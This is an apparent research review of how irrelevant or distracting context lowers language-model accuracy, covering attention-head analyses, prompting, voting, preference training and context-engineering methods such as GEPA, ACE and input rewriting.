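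One study put a short text before a simple factual question and measured how it changed the logits of the right answer and of a word from the added text. For "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the right answer was "orange". The added text could be a related fact ("On the inside, bananas are white"), an unrelated fact ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa") or one random word ("Promotion"), and the word measured was "white", "Ottawa" or "Promotion". The study tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, the largest with 13 billion weights.

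Every model raised the added word's logit after every kind of text, including the random word. These words normally had a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the added text could multiply it by 10 to 100. The size of the increase also depended on meaning. A false statement about something else, such as "Japan is in Africa" before a question about Greece, raised the logit of its last word more than a true one did.

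The effect on the right answer was less uniform. Its logit fell slightly after unrelated facts and random words in four of the five models, all except the one trained to follow instructions. Related facts sometimes helped. Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", but favoured "Spanish" when a sentence about Russian came first.

#### Switching off the heads

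Niu and colleagues then searched Llama-3.1-8B for the heads responsible. They attached an on-off switch to each of the 1,024 heads and trained the switches to widen the gap between the logits of the right answer and the distracting word, while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads.

In one test, the text "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" preceded a question about the capital of Nigeria. Berlin and Moscow ranked second and fourth among the model's predictions. With the 36 heads off, they fell to 53rd and 68th. The averages over all the capital-city test questions show the same pattern:

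| | No added text | Distracting text | Distracting text, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap between right and distracting word | 10.8 | 7.7 | 13.2 |
| Average rank of the distracting word | 1,757 | 38 | 1,290 |
| Average rank of the right answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, distracting text moved the distracting word up by more than 1,700 places, but the right answer stayed first. The gap between them was still 7.7, which made the right answer about 2,200 times as probable. Entrainment can cause an error, and so lower accuracy, only where the right answer has a small lead. Questions about the colour of a fruit's inside came much closer to an error. Their average gap after distracting text was 0.97, which made the right answer less than three times as probable as the distracting word.

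Switching off the heads lowered accuracy on other small tasks in arithmetic, spelling and translation by no more than about 3%, although the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top three or top ten predictions. The heads also differed by type of fact, with 30 for national languages and up to 110 for matching products to companies. A developer would therefore need to know the type of question before choosing which heads to turn off. Niu and colleagues do not propose the method as a remedy.

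### How a sentence about computers affects Berlin

Entrainment explains why a distracting word gains support. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, ask why the right answer loses it. Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", with different texts placed before it:

| Text placed first | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
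| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A fall of 1.1 in the logit of "Berlin" cuts its odds against any competing token whose logit stays the same to a third of what they were. The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin" nearly as much as a false statement about Germany's capital did.

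The effects were smaller across many facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, short irrelevant sentences lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 on average, but its lead over the strongest competing answer fell by only 0.28 because that answer's logit fell too. Paragraphs of about 100 tokens cut the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, short irrelevant sentences raised the right answer's logit.

The researchers followed the influence of the added text through five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and the older GPT-2 XL.

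#### From the sentence to the prediction

Each layer also contains a component called an MLP, which processes every token's vector separately. Early on, MLPs add associated information to the vector for "Germany". The irrelevant sentence left this information effectively unchanged, so a loss of facts about Germany does not explain why "Berlin" lost support. But the MLPs also added associations to "Computers", so the irrelevant word's vector came to carry more information too.

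Some heads then copy words from the added text to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Kukreja and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the information a head took from one word with information from another, while holding the attention weights fixed. The head's output moved towards the new word. But blocking these heads did not reliably help, and often weakened the model's use of helpful text.

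Other heads, in the middle layers, give high weight to possible answers, such as cities for the Germany question. When the added text contained the right answer in a matching sentence, these heads gave it a total weight of 0.19 to 0.27, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated filler. Part of this contrast is due to the researchers having selected heads that gave high weight to right answers and low weight to irrelevant text. Still, it shows that some heads can give irrelevant text very little weight.

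When the researchers blocked all the middle-layer heads from moving information directly from the irrelevant text to the last position, the text still affected the answer, and the right answer's logit rose by at most 0.17. They then left the text in place and replaced those heads' output at the last position with their output for the question alone. This recovered between 41% and 90% of the lost logit in four of the five models, but nothing reliable in Qwen. The irrelevant text must therefore have changed the middle heads' output mostly indirectly, through vectors that earlier layers had already altered.

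Replacing the heads' output is not a practical fix because it requires running the model on the clean question. It also removed 33% to 87% of the benefit of helpful added text.

#### The intrusion heads

To find a narrower target, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score:

$$\text{score} = \text{average of } a \times \max(0,\ d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{noisy}})$$

Here $a$ is the head's attention weight from the last position to the irrelevant text, and $d$ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit. A head scores highly if it attends to the irrelevant text and contributes less to the right answer's logit when that text is present. Most of the top-scoring heads are in the last third of the layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top twenty is among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities.

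The researchers then split each intrusion head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant text and the part that came from everything else. The first part promoted words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell in the second part, because the heads now drew less of it from the question.

Simple dilution, in which the distractor takes attention weight from the question, fits the results for Qwen and GPT-2 XL fairly well. In Llama and Mistral, though, nearly all the weight that moved to short irrelevant sentences came from a marker at the start of the input that holds no useful information. The largest loss of support in those two models came from what the attention heads read from the last position, which suggests that earlier layers had already changed the vector there.

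The effect of length also fits the dilution argument poorly. Kukreja and colleagues tried irrelevant texts of 1 to 300 tokens, and the drop in the right answer's logit levelled off at about 50 tokens. If dilution caused most of the drop, the drop should have kept growing with length. These texts are much shorter than the distractors in NoisyBench, so dilution may matter more at 12,000 tokens.

The distractor's content may also matter less than the example suggests. When the researchers compared irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same length, the irrelevant text still increased support for distracting words, but much of the difference in support for the right answer disappeared. Part of the drop in support for the right answer may come from having any text at all before the question.

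#### Masking ten heads

As a practical test, Kukreja and colleagues masked about ten intrusion heads in each model, or roughly 1% of all heads. Masking stops a head from moving information from the context into the last position. Softmax then redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining tokens, so if a head had given 0.2 of its weight to the context, every other weight grows by a quarter. They chose the heads using simple factual questions, left out those that also help the model use relevant text, and kept the same set for every test.

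The results are the share of lost accuracy that each change recovered, averaged over up to four models. GSM-DC and GSM-IC contain school maths problems with irrelevant facts. HotpotQA and PubMedQA contain questions with both relevant and irrelevant documents.

| Test | About ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Oracle replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
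| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

On GSM-IC, for example, Mistral solved 66% of clean problems but only 38% of noisy ones, and the mask raised its score on the noisy problems to 51%. Masking twenty heads worked less well, probably because the larger set included heads that also process useful text.

Each time the model writes a token, the oracle replacement swaps the whole vector at the last position for the one from a clean run. It is called an oracle because it uses information that nobody would have in practice. The result of 97.6% is less remarkable than it looks, because the swap in the Llama model takes place at layer 30 of 32, after most of the computation that determines the next token. The swap therefore nearly amounts to giving the model the clean answer.

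The figure for masking also needs caution. The GSM-IC result covers only two models. When only the conditions in which the researchers tried all three changes are counted, an appendix gives 45.3% for PubMedQA, which lowers the average to about 52%. On the factual questions used to find the heads, the mask clearly raised the right answer's probability in only three of the five models, and it lowered that probability in Llama after long irrelevant paragraphs.

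Masking is harder to use when helpful and irrelevant text appear together, as they usually do in RAG. In that case, masking the whole context made the right answer less probable in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The mask doesn't determine which text is relevant, so someone would have to identify the irrelevant part first.

All five models in the circuit analysis are small base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or reason at length. Larger models, with up to 72 billion weights, appear only in a test of the oracle replacement. Nobody has shown that the same heads or steps cause the errors of the reasoning models in NoisyBench.

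### What happens in a reasoning model

Lee and colleagues looked for signs of distraction in reasoning models, mostly by measuring their output. They used a program that compares the meaning of texts to score how similar each distractor was to its question, then sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of thought. Distractor length did not explain the longer chains, since longer distractors went with slightly shorter outputs.

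This is consistent with the idea that distractors compete with useful text, but it does not isolate the effect of similarity. Each group combines all three kinds of distractor, and the most similar group is probably mostly hard negatives. Some of those look like false evidence, which could also lower accuracy.

In a second analysis, Lee and colleagues gave models between zero and ten hard negatives and measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy rose steadily with the number of hard negatives, which they interpret as growing uncertainty. However, they based each answer's score on its ten most uncertain tokens. A longer answer has more chances to include very uncertain tokens, so the score could rise with length alone. They also didn't test equal amounts of random text, so the rise may be due to longer input rather than the hard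 negatives themselves.

In the third analysis, Lee and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B's attention to misleading text added to simple arithmetic problems. One problem begins "You have a cat and a dog" and adds a probability that the animals have certain weights. Attention to the added text was much higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

This correlation could arise in several ways. Attention to the distractor may have caused the errors, or harder problems might produce both more errors and more attention to everything in the input. The errors could also cause the attention, because once a model has started to use the cat's weight in its calculation, it has to keep attending to that number as it writes. Lee and colleagues note that a model may also attend to a distractor in order to dismiss it. A large attention weight does not necessarily mean a large effect,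 because the effect also depends on what information the head passes on.

Showing that attention caused the errors would require blocking it and seeing whether the answers improved. Kukreja and colleagues blocked it in their small base models, and the answers partly recovered. This is better evidence that attention to distractors does harm, but it also suggests that direct attention in a few heads accounts for only part of the harm.

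### What an instruction could change

None of these experiments tested an instruction to ignore irrelevant text, so we can only infer its likely effect. Such an instruction can help only by changing how the model processes the distractors, for example by widening the score gap between useful and useless tokens. That seems possible, since some heads already weight text very differently depending on the question. Niu and colleagues tested only one instruction-trained model, and it was the only model whose support for the right answer did not fall after irrelevant text, though it still favoured words it had just seen.

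The position of the instruction may matter because, in models of this kind, a token's vector does not depend on later tokens. An instruction placed before a distractor can change both the distractor's vectors and how the model later uses them, while one placed after it can change only that later use. Wording might matter too, because "ignore the sentence about computers" repeats the word "computers", and entrainment could then raise its probability further.

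An instruction is therefore likely to reduce distraction in some models without removing it. In the middle-layer experiment, blocking the heads' direct access to the distractor recovered very little, because the distractor's influence had already spread to other vectors. An instruction that only redirected attention in those layers would act too late to prevent that spread.

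## Does it help to tell a model to ignore irrelevant material?

The easiest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore irrelevant material. Shi and colleagues (2023) found that this helped somewhat on short maths problems. But in *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found almost no benefit when they used distractors that had already made a model fail.

### One useless sentence

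Shi and colleagues took 100 school maths problems and added one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each. In one problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, so her balance is $76. The added sentence gives her mother's monthly rent as $10. With three different prompts, the model subtracted the rent too and answered $66.

The researchers built such sentences from templates so that they could vary the topic, the names and the size of the numbers, and they checked by hand that none of the sentences changed the answer. They tested 4,000 noisy problems, about 40 for each original.

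Most of the results come from code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model. With chain-of-thought prompting, which puts a worked example with step-by-step reasoning before the problem, the model solved 95.0% of the clean problems and 72.4% of the noisy ones. Adding the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" above the example raised accuracy on the noisy problems to 77.8%. A general line about solving school maths problems made no significant difference on its own, so the gain came from the sentence about irrelevant information.

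The paper does not report clean accuracy with the instruction on the same 100 problems. On two larger sets of ordinary maths problems, the instruction changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +1.3 points across three kinds of prompt, so it seems to have made the model harder to distract rather than better at maths. If clean accuracy on the 100 problems stayed at 95.0%, the instruction narrowed the gap between clean and noisy accuracy by about a quarter, from 22.6 points to 17.2.

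The original gap of 22.6 points probably overstates the harm done by irrelevant material itself. The researchers kept only problems that at least one of their prompts had already solved, and the same chain-of-thought prompt scored only about 60% on a wider set. The model probably solved some of the 100 problems by luck and would have failed them after any small change in wording. The overstatement doesn't affect the comparison between noisy scores with and without the instruction.

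### Average accuracy and consistency

On the stricter measure, the instruction raised the score from 6% to 15%. That is still far below the 77.8% average because a problem counts as solved only if the model answers every noisy variant of it correctly.

If a model solves each variant with probability $p$, and its errors on different variants are independent, it solves all $k$ variants with probability $p^k$. For ten variants and an accuracy of 78%, this gives

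$$0.78^{10} \approx 0.08.$$

If errors were independent, a model that is right nearly four times out of five would solve all ten variants of a problem only 8% of the time, and with 40 variants it would almost never succeed. The actual rate is 15%, so the errors are not independent. The model solves some problems despite every distractor, while other problems account for many of the failures. If it solved either all or none of the variants of each problem, the strict score would equal the average.

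The strict score also falls as testers add variants, so it's only comparable between tests with the same number of variants. The average is more useful to someone who asks a question once, while the strict score matters more to someone who needs the same answer whatever else is in the input.

### Examples, voting and longer prompts

A developer can show the model how to ignore distractors instead of telling it to. Shi and colleagues used a worked example in which Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many apples they have together. In a second version, the researchers added "Liz has 4 peaches" and left the solution unchanged, so the example showed a solution that ignores a distractor.

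They also tested majority voting, in which the model answers the same question 20 times with some randomness and the most common answer is used. The table gives code-davinci-002's accuracy on noisy inputs with chain-of-thought prompting and with least-to-most prompting, in which the model breaks the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.

| | Chain of thought, average | Chain of thought, every variant | Least-to-most, average | Least-to-most, every variant |
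|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72.4% | 6% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Instruction to ignore | 77.8% | 15% | 80.6% | 25% |
| Distractor in the example | 76.8% | 14% | 80.7% | 28% |
| Both | 78.1% | 17% | 82.8% | 28% |
| Plain prompt, 20 votes | 88.1% | 30% | 93.4% | 45% |

The instruction and the altered example worked about equally well, and combining them added little for chain-of-thought prompting. Voting helped much more. It raised clean accuracy slightly, to 96.0% with chain-of-thought prompting and 99.0% with least-to-most, and it also made the model more robust, narrowing the gap between clean and noisy accuracy from 22.6 points to 7.9 and from 16.5 to 5.6, respectively.

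Even so, the best strict score was only 45%. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but it makes errors more frequent when a distractor usually leads the model to the same wrong answer. Suppose that a model's wrong answers to a noisy problem are all the same. If the model is right 70% of the time, a vote over 20 answers will be right about 97% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, the vote will be right about 3% of the time. Voting also requires the model to generate 20 answers for every question.

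Using more worked examples had mixed effects. Shi and colleagues compared their single example with a set of four that other researchers had found worked best on ordinary school problems. Without the instruction, the four examples raised accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. On noisy problems that needed more than two steps, they lowered it from 70.8% to 69.4%.

The instruction also helped less in the longer prompt. With one example, it raised accuracy on noisy inputs by more than 5 points, for both two-step and longer problems. With four examples, it added 1.2 points for each. The researchers suggest that the model overfits to the extra examples, copying their pattern too closely. A developer who picks a prompt by its accuracy on clean inputs may pick one that is worse on noisy inputs.

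The instruction also helped on reports of football games, where a question concerns a few details in a long passage. It raised two OpenAI models' scores by 1.0 to 2.6 points with the two prompting methods. The passages already contain irrelevant facts, so this test is more realistic than one that inserts an irrelevant sentence. But there was no clean version of the passages for comparison, so the gains may not come from better resistance to distraction.

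### Distractors that had already made a model fail

Huang and colleagues searched for distractors that caused errors, whereas Shi and colleagues had written theirs without checking which ones did. Huang's team used multiple-choice questions from four existing tests of general knowledge, common sense, elementary science and common misconceptions.

For each wrong option, a language model wrote one sentence that made the option seem more plausible without naming it or contradicting the right answer. A target model then answered the altered question five times. If it failed all five times, the question joined the test set. Otherwise the search could add further sentences, starting from the most promising version so far. It ranked the versions by

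$$V = \frac{e^{2/r}}{d},$$

where $r$ is the share of the five answers that were correct and $d$ is the depth of the search, which grows as the search adds sentences. A version that the target gets right once in five attempts has $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, in the numerator. One that it gets right four times has $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. The search therefore strongly favours distractors that nearly always work. It discarded any question whose meaning appeared to change or whose length grew more than tenfold.

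The researchers tested the results on seven models, first with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and then with an added instruction to focus on directly relevant information and "ignore any irrelevant or distracting details".

| Model | Clean | With distractors | With distractors and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.0% | 18.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 86.0% | 23.7% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 24.7% | 25.1% |
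| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.0% | 33.4% | 34.3% |
| o1-mini | 86.0% | 37.4% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 39.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9% | 49.5% | 48.1% |

The distractors lowered average accuracy by 52 points, and telling the models to ignore irrelevant material recovered about half a point. The instruction slightly lowered the scores of Claude and of o1-mini, the only reasoning model in the group.

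Even the largest gain, 2.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, may not be a real benefit. GPT-4o-mini was probably the target of the search, since its score matches the one reported for questions designed to make it fail. If so, the search kept questions that GPT-4o-mini had failed with the ordinary prompt, and almost any change to that prompt might have led it to answer a few correctly.

Huang and colleagues conclude that prompting can't fix this weakness. The models could answer most of the questions when there were no distractors, but directly telling them to ignore the distractors made almost no difference. The researchers infer that distractors interfere with how a model selects an answer, at a level that instructions don't affect.

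Their results support a narrower conclusion, because they tried only one instruction. They did not test majority voting or worked examples with distractors, although both had helped at least as much in the earlier study. The distractors were also unusually harmful. When a model wrote distracting sentences in a single attempt, without the search, average accuracy fell by only 7 points. They did not test the instruction on those milder distractors, which are probably closer to ordinary clutter.

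Some of the added sentences are also not clearly irrelevant. One question asks how coffee affects growth, and the expected answer is that it doesn't. The added text mentions studies suggesting that too much caffeine in adolescence may reduce bone density and affect growth. A model could follow the instruction and still use this text, because the text bears directly on the question and is closer to misleading evidence than to noise.

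Five computer science students checked 800 of the altered questions and judged that the right answer had stayed the same in 91% to 99% of them, depending on the test. Changes to the right answer therefore explain little of the 52-point drop. But a sentence can still be evidence for a wrong answer even if it leaves the right answer unchanged.

#### The training experiment

Huang and colleagues also collected about 1,200 training examples, kept a fifth of them for testing and used most of the rest to train three small models. All three improved substantially:

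| Model | Accuracy with distractors, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 25.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 44.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.5% | 68.0% |

The small Phi model overtook GPT-4o, which scored 56.8% on the same test questions without extra training. The researchers kept all versions of each question together in either the training or the test set, so the models could not have succeeded by memorising the test answers.

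The models were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), not SFT, so the gains in the table are not evidence that SFT works. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one wrong, and makes the correct answer more probable relative to the wrong one. SFT would have used only the correct answers. The study used SFT only to train classifiers that predicted which questions the search could break.

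The researchers argue that the models learned to resist distraction instead of learning new facts. As evidence, they report that between 76% and 82% of "original incorrect answers" stayed incorrect after training. These figures must refer to the clean questions. The Phi model got 80.5% of the questions with distractors wrong before training, so if 82% of those errors had remained, its score afterwards could have been at most 34%, but it was higher. The figures support the argument fairly well, though about a fifth of the errors on clean questions disappeared.

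The models may also have learned to avoid whichever option the added text seems to support. A model could score well on this data that way, because the added text always favours a wrong option, but the habit would be harmful in RAG, where the documents often support the right answer. Huang and colleagues do not report results with helpful text or other kinds of noise, or the trained models' accuracy on clean inputs.

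### Where to put the question

A developer can also reorder the input without changing the words. In NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues normally put the distractors first and the question last. They did this mainly because when an old chat was the distractor and came after the question, models tended to reply to the last message in the chat instead of answering the question.

When they varied the order, putting old chats after the question caused the largest drop in accuracy. They also describe losses with random documents and hard negatives placed "before the question". They probably meant "after", because they go on to recommend putting the question at the end of the input and anything that comes from tools before it.

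The advice to put the question at the end is plausible, but following it isn't enough to make models robust. The large losses in the main NoisyBench results all occurred with the question already there.

Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, used the opposite order, putting a school maths problem before Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles that took up as much as 90% of the model's context window. Accuracy fell by an average of 56 percentage points across ten models. GPT-4o lost 62.5 points, but the reasoning model o1-preview lost only 3.6, or two questions out of 56.

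In many of the failures, the model no longer seems to be answering the question. One problem asked how many apps Travis had on his tablet after deleting some and downloading others. The model replied with facts about an American military medal and the International Date Line, which presumably came from the added pages. In about 30% of cases with this kind of noise, models gave no answer and often repeated themselves until they reached their length limit.

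This test can't show how much the order mattered, because the added text was also extremely long. The prompt also introduced the text as context "you may find useful", which is nearly the opposite of telling the model to ignore it. A fair test would use the same text and change only the order or the introduction.

If the question comes last, the model processes the documents before it has the question, which may be a drawback. Putting the question both before and after the documents might help, but neither group reports trying it.

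### Why the effect is limited

A model can follow an instruction to ignore irrelevant material only if it can recognise that material. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that failure to recognise it is part of the problem. With the plain chain-of-thought prompt, accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was off-topic but 63.1% when it was on-topic. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a person in the problem, such as Lucy's mother in a problem about Lucy. Models make more errors when the distractor looks more relevant, which is also when "ignore irrelevant information" gives them the least guidance.

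This explanation is compatible with the paper's finding that, among 20 answers to the same noisy problem, at least one was correct for 99.7% of problems. Even a model with only a 25% chance of being right on each attempt would succeed at least once in 99.7% of cases. The result shows that distraction rarely makes a problem impossible, but not that the model reliably recognises distractors.

The instruction may also help little because it leaves the distractor in the input, where it can still alter the model's internal vectors before the answer begins. This fits the small gains in these studies, but none of them examined the models' internal vectors to test it. Majority voting also leaves the distractor in the input, yet it removed about two-thirds of the gap, so this can't be the whole explanation.

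An instruction to ignore irrelevant material may also help much less in one setting than in another. The same instruction added 5.4 points with one worked example but only 1.2 with four. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, it added 2.9 points with chain-of-thought prompting and 0.4 with least-to-most. The document-search format in NoisyBench and the rewriting prompt in GSM-Noise had similarly small average effects. Neither study isolated the effect of a plain instruction to ignore irrelevant text, so they don't show how well one would work on newer reasoning models.

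### The case for prompting

Prompting is still worth trying because it is easy and has few drawbacks. The instruction adds one sentence to the input and had almost no effect on ordinary maths problems. Developers can use it with models whose weights they cannot access, and can remove it if it doesn't help. Prompting also carries no risk of catastrophic forgetting.

On short problems, several small prompt changes together can have a worthwhile effect. Shi and colleagues got 72.4% accuracy on noisy problems with a plain chain-of-thought prompt, and 82.8% when they combined least-to-most prompting, an instruction to ignore irrelevant material, and an example containing a distractor. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for both prompts, so the better one roughly halved the gap between clean and noisy accuracy without voting or training. The share of problems that the model solved in every variant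 rose from 6% to 28%.

Majority voting is worth the extra computation when errors have serious consequences and the model is usually right. Shi and colleagues do not report results for voting combined with the instruction or the altered example, so prompting might have done better on their problems than the best results in the table.

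## Can context engineering remove the noise first?

An instruction to ignore irrelevant text leaves that text in the input, where it can still affect the answer. Removing the text before the model starts on the question would be safer. Lee and colleagues list context engineering among the remedies that fail, but the three methods they tested don't remove text. They improve the instructions or notes that a model works with and leave the documents and old chats in place before the question.

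Other methods filter the material itself by dropping whole passages, compress it by rewriting it in fewer words, or isolate it by giving each task a fresh input without unrelated text. These methods have had some clear successes, but they can also remove text that the model needs.

### Three methods that improve the advice

#### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate the work of a person who keeps revising a prompt. The developer supplies a first prompt, some example tasks and a way of scoring the answers. The procedure then repeats four steps:

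1. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs the model on a few of the tasks.
2. It collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any feedback in words, such as the error message from a program that failed.
3. A language model reads all of this, works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. The model tries the same tasks again with the revised prompt. If the score rises, the prompt joins the pool and gets a score on every task in a second set.

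To choose which prompt to revise next, GEPA keeps the prompts that do best on at least one task, drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every task, and picks from the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks. A prompt that is mediocre on average but good at one unusual kind of task can therefore be kept and revised, so later prompts can build on what it does well. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average.

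Evolving the prompts raised the average score across six tests from 45.2 to 54.9 for the small open model Qwen3 8B, and from 53.0 to 65.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. The largest gain was on HotpotQA, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. GPT-4.1 Mini's score there rose from 38 to 69. One evolved prompt includes instructions for writing the second search query. If the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region. These instructions help add missing facts to the input, but they don't remove noise from it.

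Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for prompts that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on problems from AIME, the mathematics contest, while still describing the task correctly. The resulting prompt mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and it cut accuracy on the 2025 contest from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the answer placeholder copied from the instructions instead of an actual answer, so the trivia seem to have interfered with the formatting rule more than with the maths. The experiment also shows that GEPA optimises whatever score it is given, so it might find a prompt that helps against noise if developers scored prompts on noisy examples.

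#### Dynamic Cheatsheet

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) gives a model notes that it keeps from one question to the next. In the cumulative version, the model reads the notes and the new question and writes an answer. A second call to the model then decides what to add, correct or delete in the notes, without being told whether the answer was right. Another version looks up the three most similar earlier questions and updates the notes before answering.

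The second version raised GPT-4o's score from 10% to 99% on a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24. Early on, the model wrote a short program that tries every combination, saved it in the notes and kept reusing it. With the same instructions but empty notes, GPT-4o scored 19%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic itself, and its score rose only from 12% to 14%.

The notes contributed less to other gains. On the 2024 AIME, the cumulative version raised Claude's score from 23.3% to 50.0%, but Claude reached 36.7% with the new instructions and empty notes, so the notes account for only half of the gain. On engineering questions, the cumulative version lowered GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 44.0%. Suzgun and colleagues also report minimal or inconsistent gains for DeepSeek R1 and o1, two reasoning models that wrote very long solutions.

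#### Agentic Context Engineering

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a method that divides the note-keeping among three roles, all of which one model can play. A generator attempts the task, a reflector extracts lessons from the attempt, and a curator turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to a growing "playbook" and removes near-duplicates. Each entry records how often the generator marked it as helpful or harmful.

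The researchers added entries one at a time because they had seen a model lose most of its notes when it rewrote them all at once. In one run of Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model replaced 18,282 tokens of notes with 122 tokens in a single step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored without any notes.

On AppWorld, a test where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email, ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 59.4. It reached 57.2 without the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had worked. On two tests of financial analysis, ACE raised the average from 69.1 to 81.9 when it had the correct answers. When it learned during the test without them, one score rose from 67.5 to 78.5 and the other fell from 70.7 to 67.3. Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered both scores under the same conditions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain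 that without reliable feedback, misleading lessons can get into the notes and make them worse.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) extends this approach by having an agent also revise the procedure for building the context. Its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, so the right amount of advice seems to vary widely.

### How Lee and colleagues tested them

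Lee and colleagues ran the three methods on NoisyBench, using the code each method's developers had published. GEPA started from the document-search prompt that had made little difference on its own. Dynamic Cheatsheet ran in its cumulative version and started with empty notes. ACE made one pass through its examples and could build a playbook of up to 80,000 tokens. Gemini 3, which is newer than any of the models tested, revised the prompts and maintained the notes.

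The paper plots the results for the three kinds of noise in a chart, whose caption describes the gains over the untreated model as limited. The text gives no figures and concludes only that context engineering "does not noticeably improve robustness". As with prompting and SFT, the paper reports no score on clean inputs for comparison.

None of the three methods was built to delete text from the current input. GEPA rewrites only the instructions, so it is an automated form of prompting. Dynamic Cheatsheet can delete old notes and ACE can merge duplicate entries, but the model still gets each new question with all its distractors. Both methods also make the input longer. A full playbook of 80,000 tokens would be more than six times as long as a 12,000-token distractor, and any entry irrelevant to the current question would be another distractor.

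ACE depends on the model's ability to ignore irrelevant context, which is what NoisyBench tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that developers should give models long, detailed contexts and let the models pick out what is relevant. A model that can't ignore an irrelevant document may not be able to ignore an irrelevant playbook entry either.

There were other reasons to expect small gains, even without noise. All the models in NoisyBench are reasoning models, which had gained little from Dynamic Cheatsheet. Dynamic Cheatsheet also works best when the questions are similar, as in the number puzzle, while NoisyBench combines eleven different tests. ACE works best on tasks that need detailed specialist knowledge, and its developers warn that tasks like HotpotQA often do better with brief instructions.

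Lee and colleagues also don't fully explain where the feedback came from. They write that SFT and RL require training data, unlike prompting and context engineering. But GEPA needs scored examples, and they don't name any in their description of the set-up. They also don't specify whether ACE's reflector had the correct answers. If it had only the model's own noisy attempts, the earlier financial tests suggest that the playbook could have done harm. The single pass probably mattered less, since additional passes had added only 2.6 points on AppWorld.

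The experiment therefore shows that three ways of improving a model's advice did little against noise in one set-up. It provides almost no evidence about removing the noise, and Lee and colleagues themselves call for agents that filter noisy inputs.

### Methods that remove the text

#### Rewriting the input

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, tested an early method of this kind. The model first rewrites the input without its irrelevant parts, then answers using only the rewritten version. The model doesn't process the deleted text when it answers, so that text can't affect its internal vectors at that step.

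In one example, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has three times as many, and Mary then adds 10 more, which gives her 25. The problem also says that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, included the books in an equation and answered 328. When it rewrote the problem before solving it, it left out the sentence about Max and got 25.

On Shi and colleagues' maths problems with on-topic distractors, rewriting raised this model's accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. It helped more with factual questions to which a user had added a guess, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure". Accuracy on these questions was 82.0% without the guesses, 62.8% with them, and 80.3% after rewriting, so rewriting recovered about nine-tenths of the loss.

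The guesses were probably easier to remove because they have a recognisable form and the rewriting prompt told the model to take out the user's opinions. A sentence about Max's books, by contrast, looks much like the sentences needed to solve the problem. Some of the guesses were correct and had raised the model's accuracy, so rewriting removed that benefit along with the harm.

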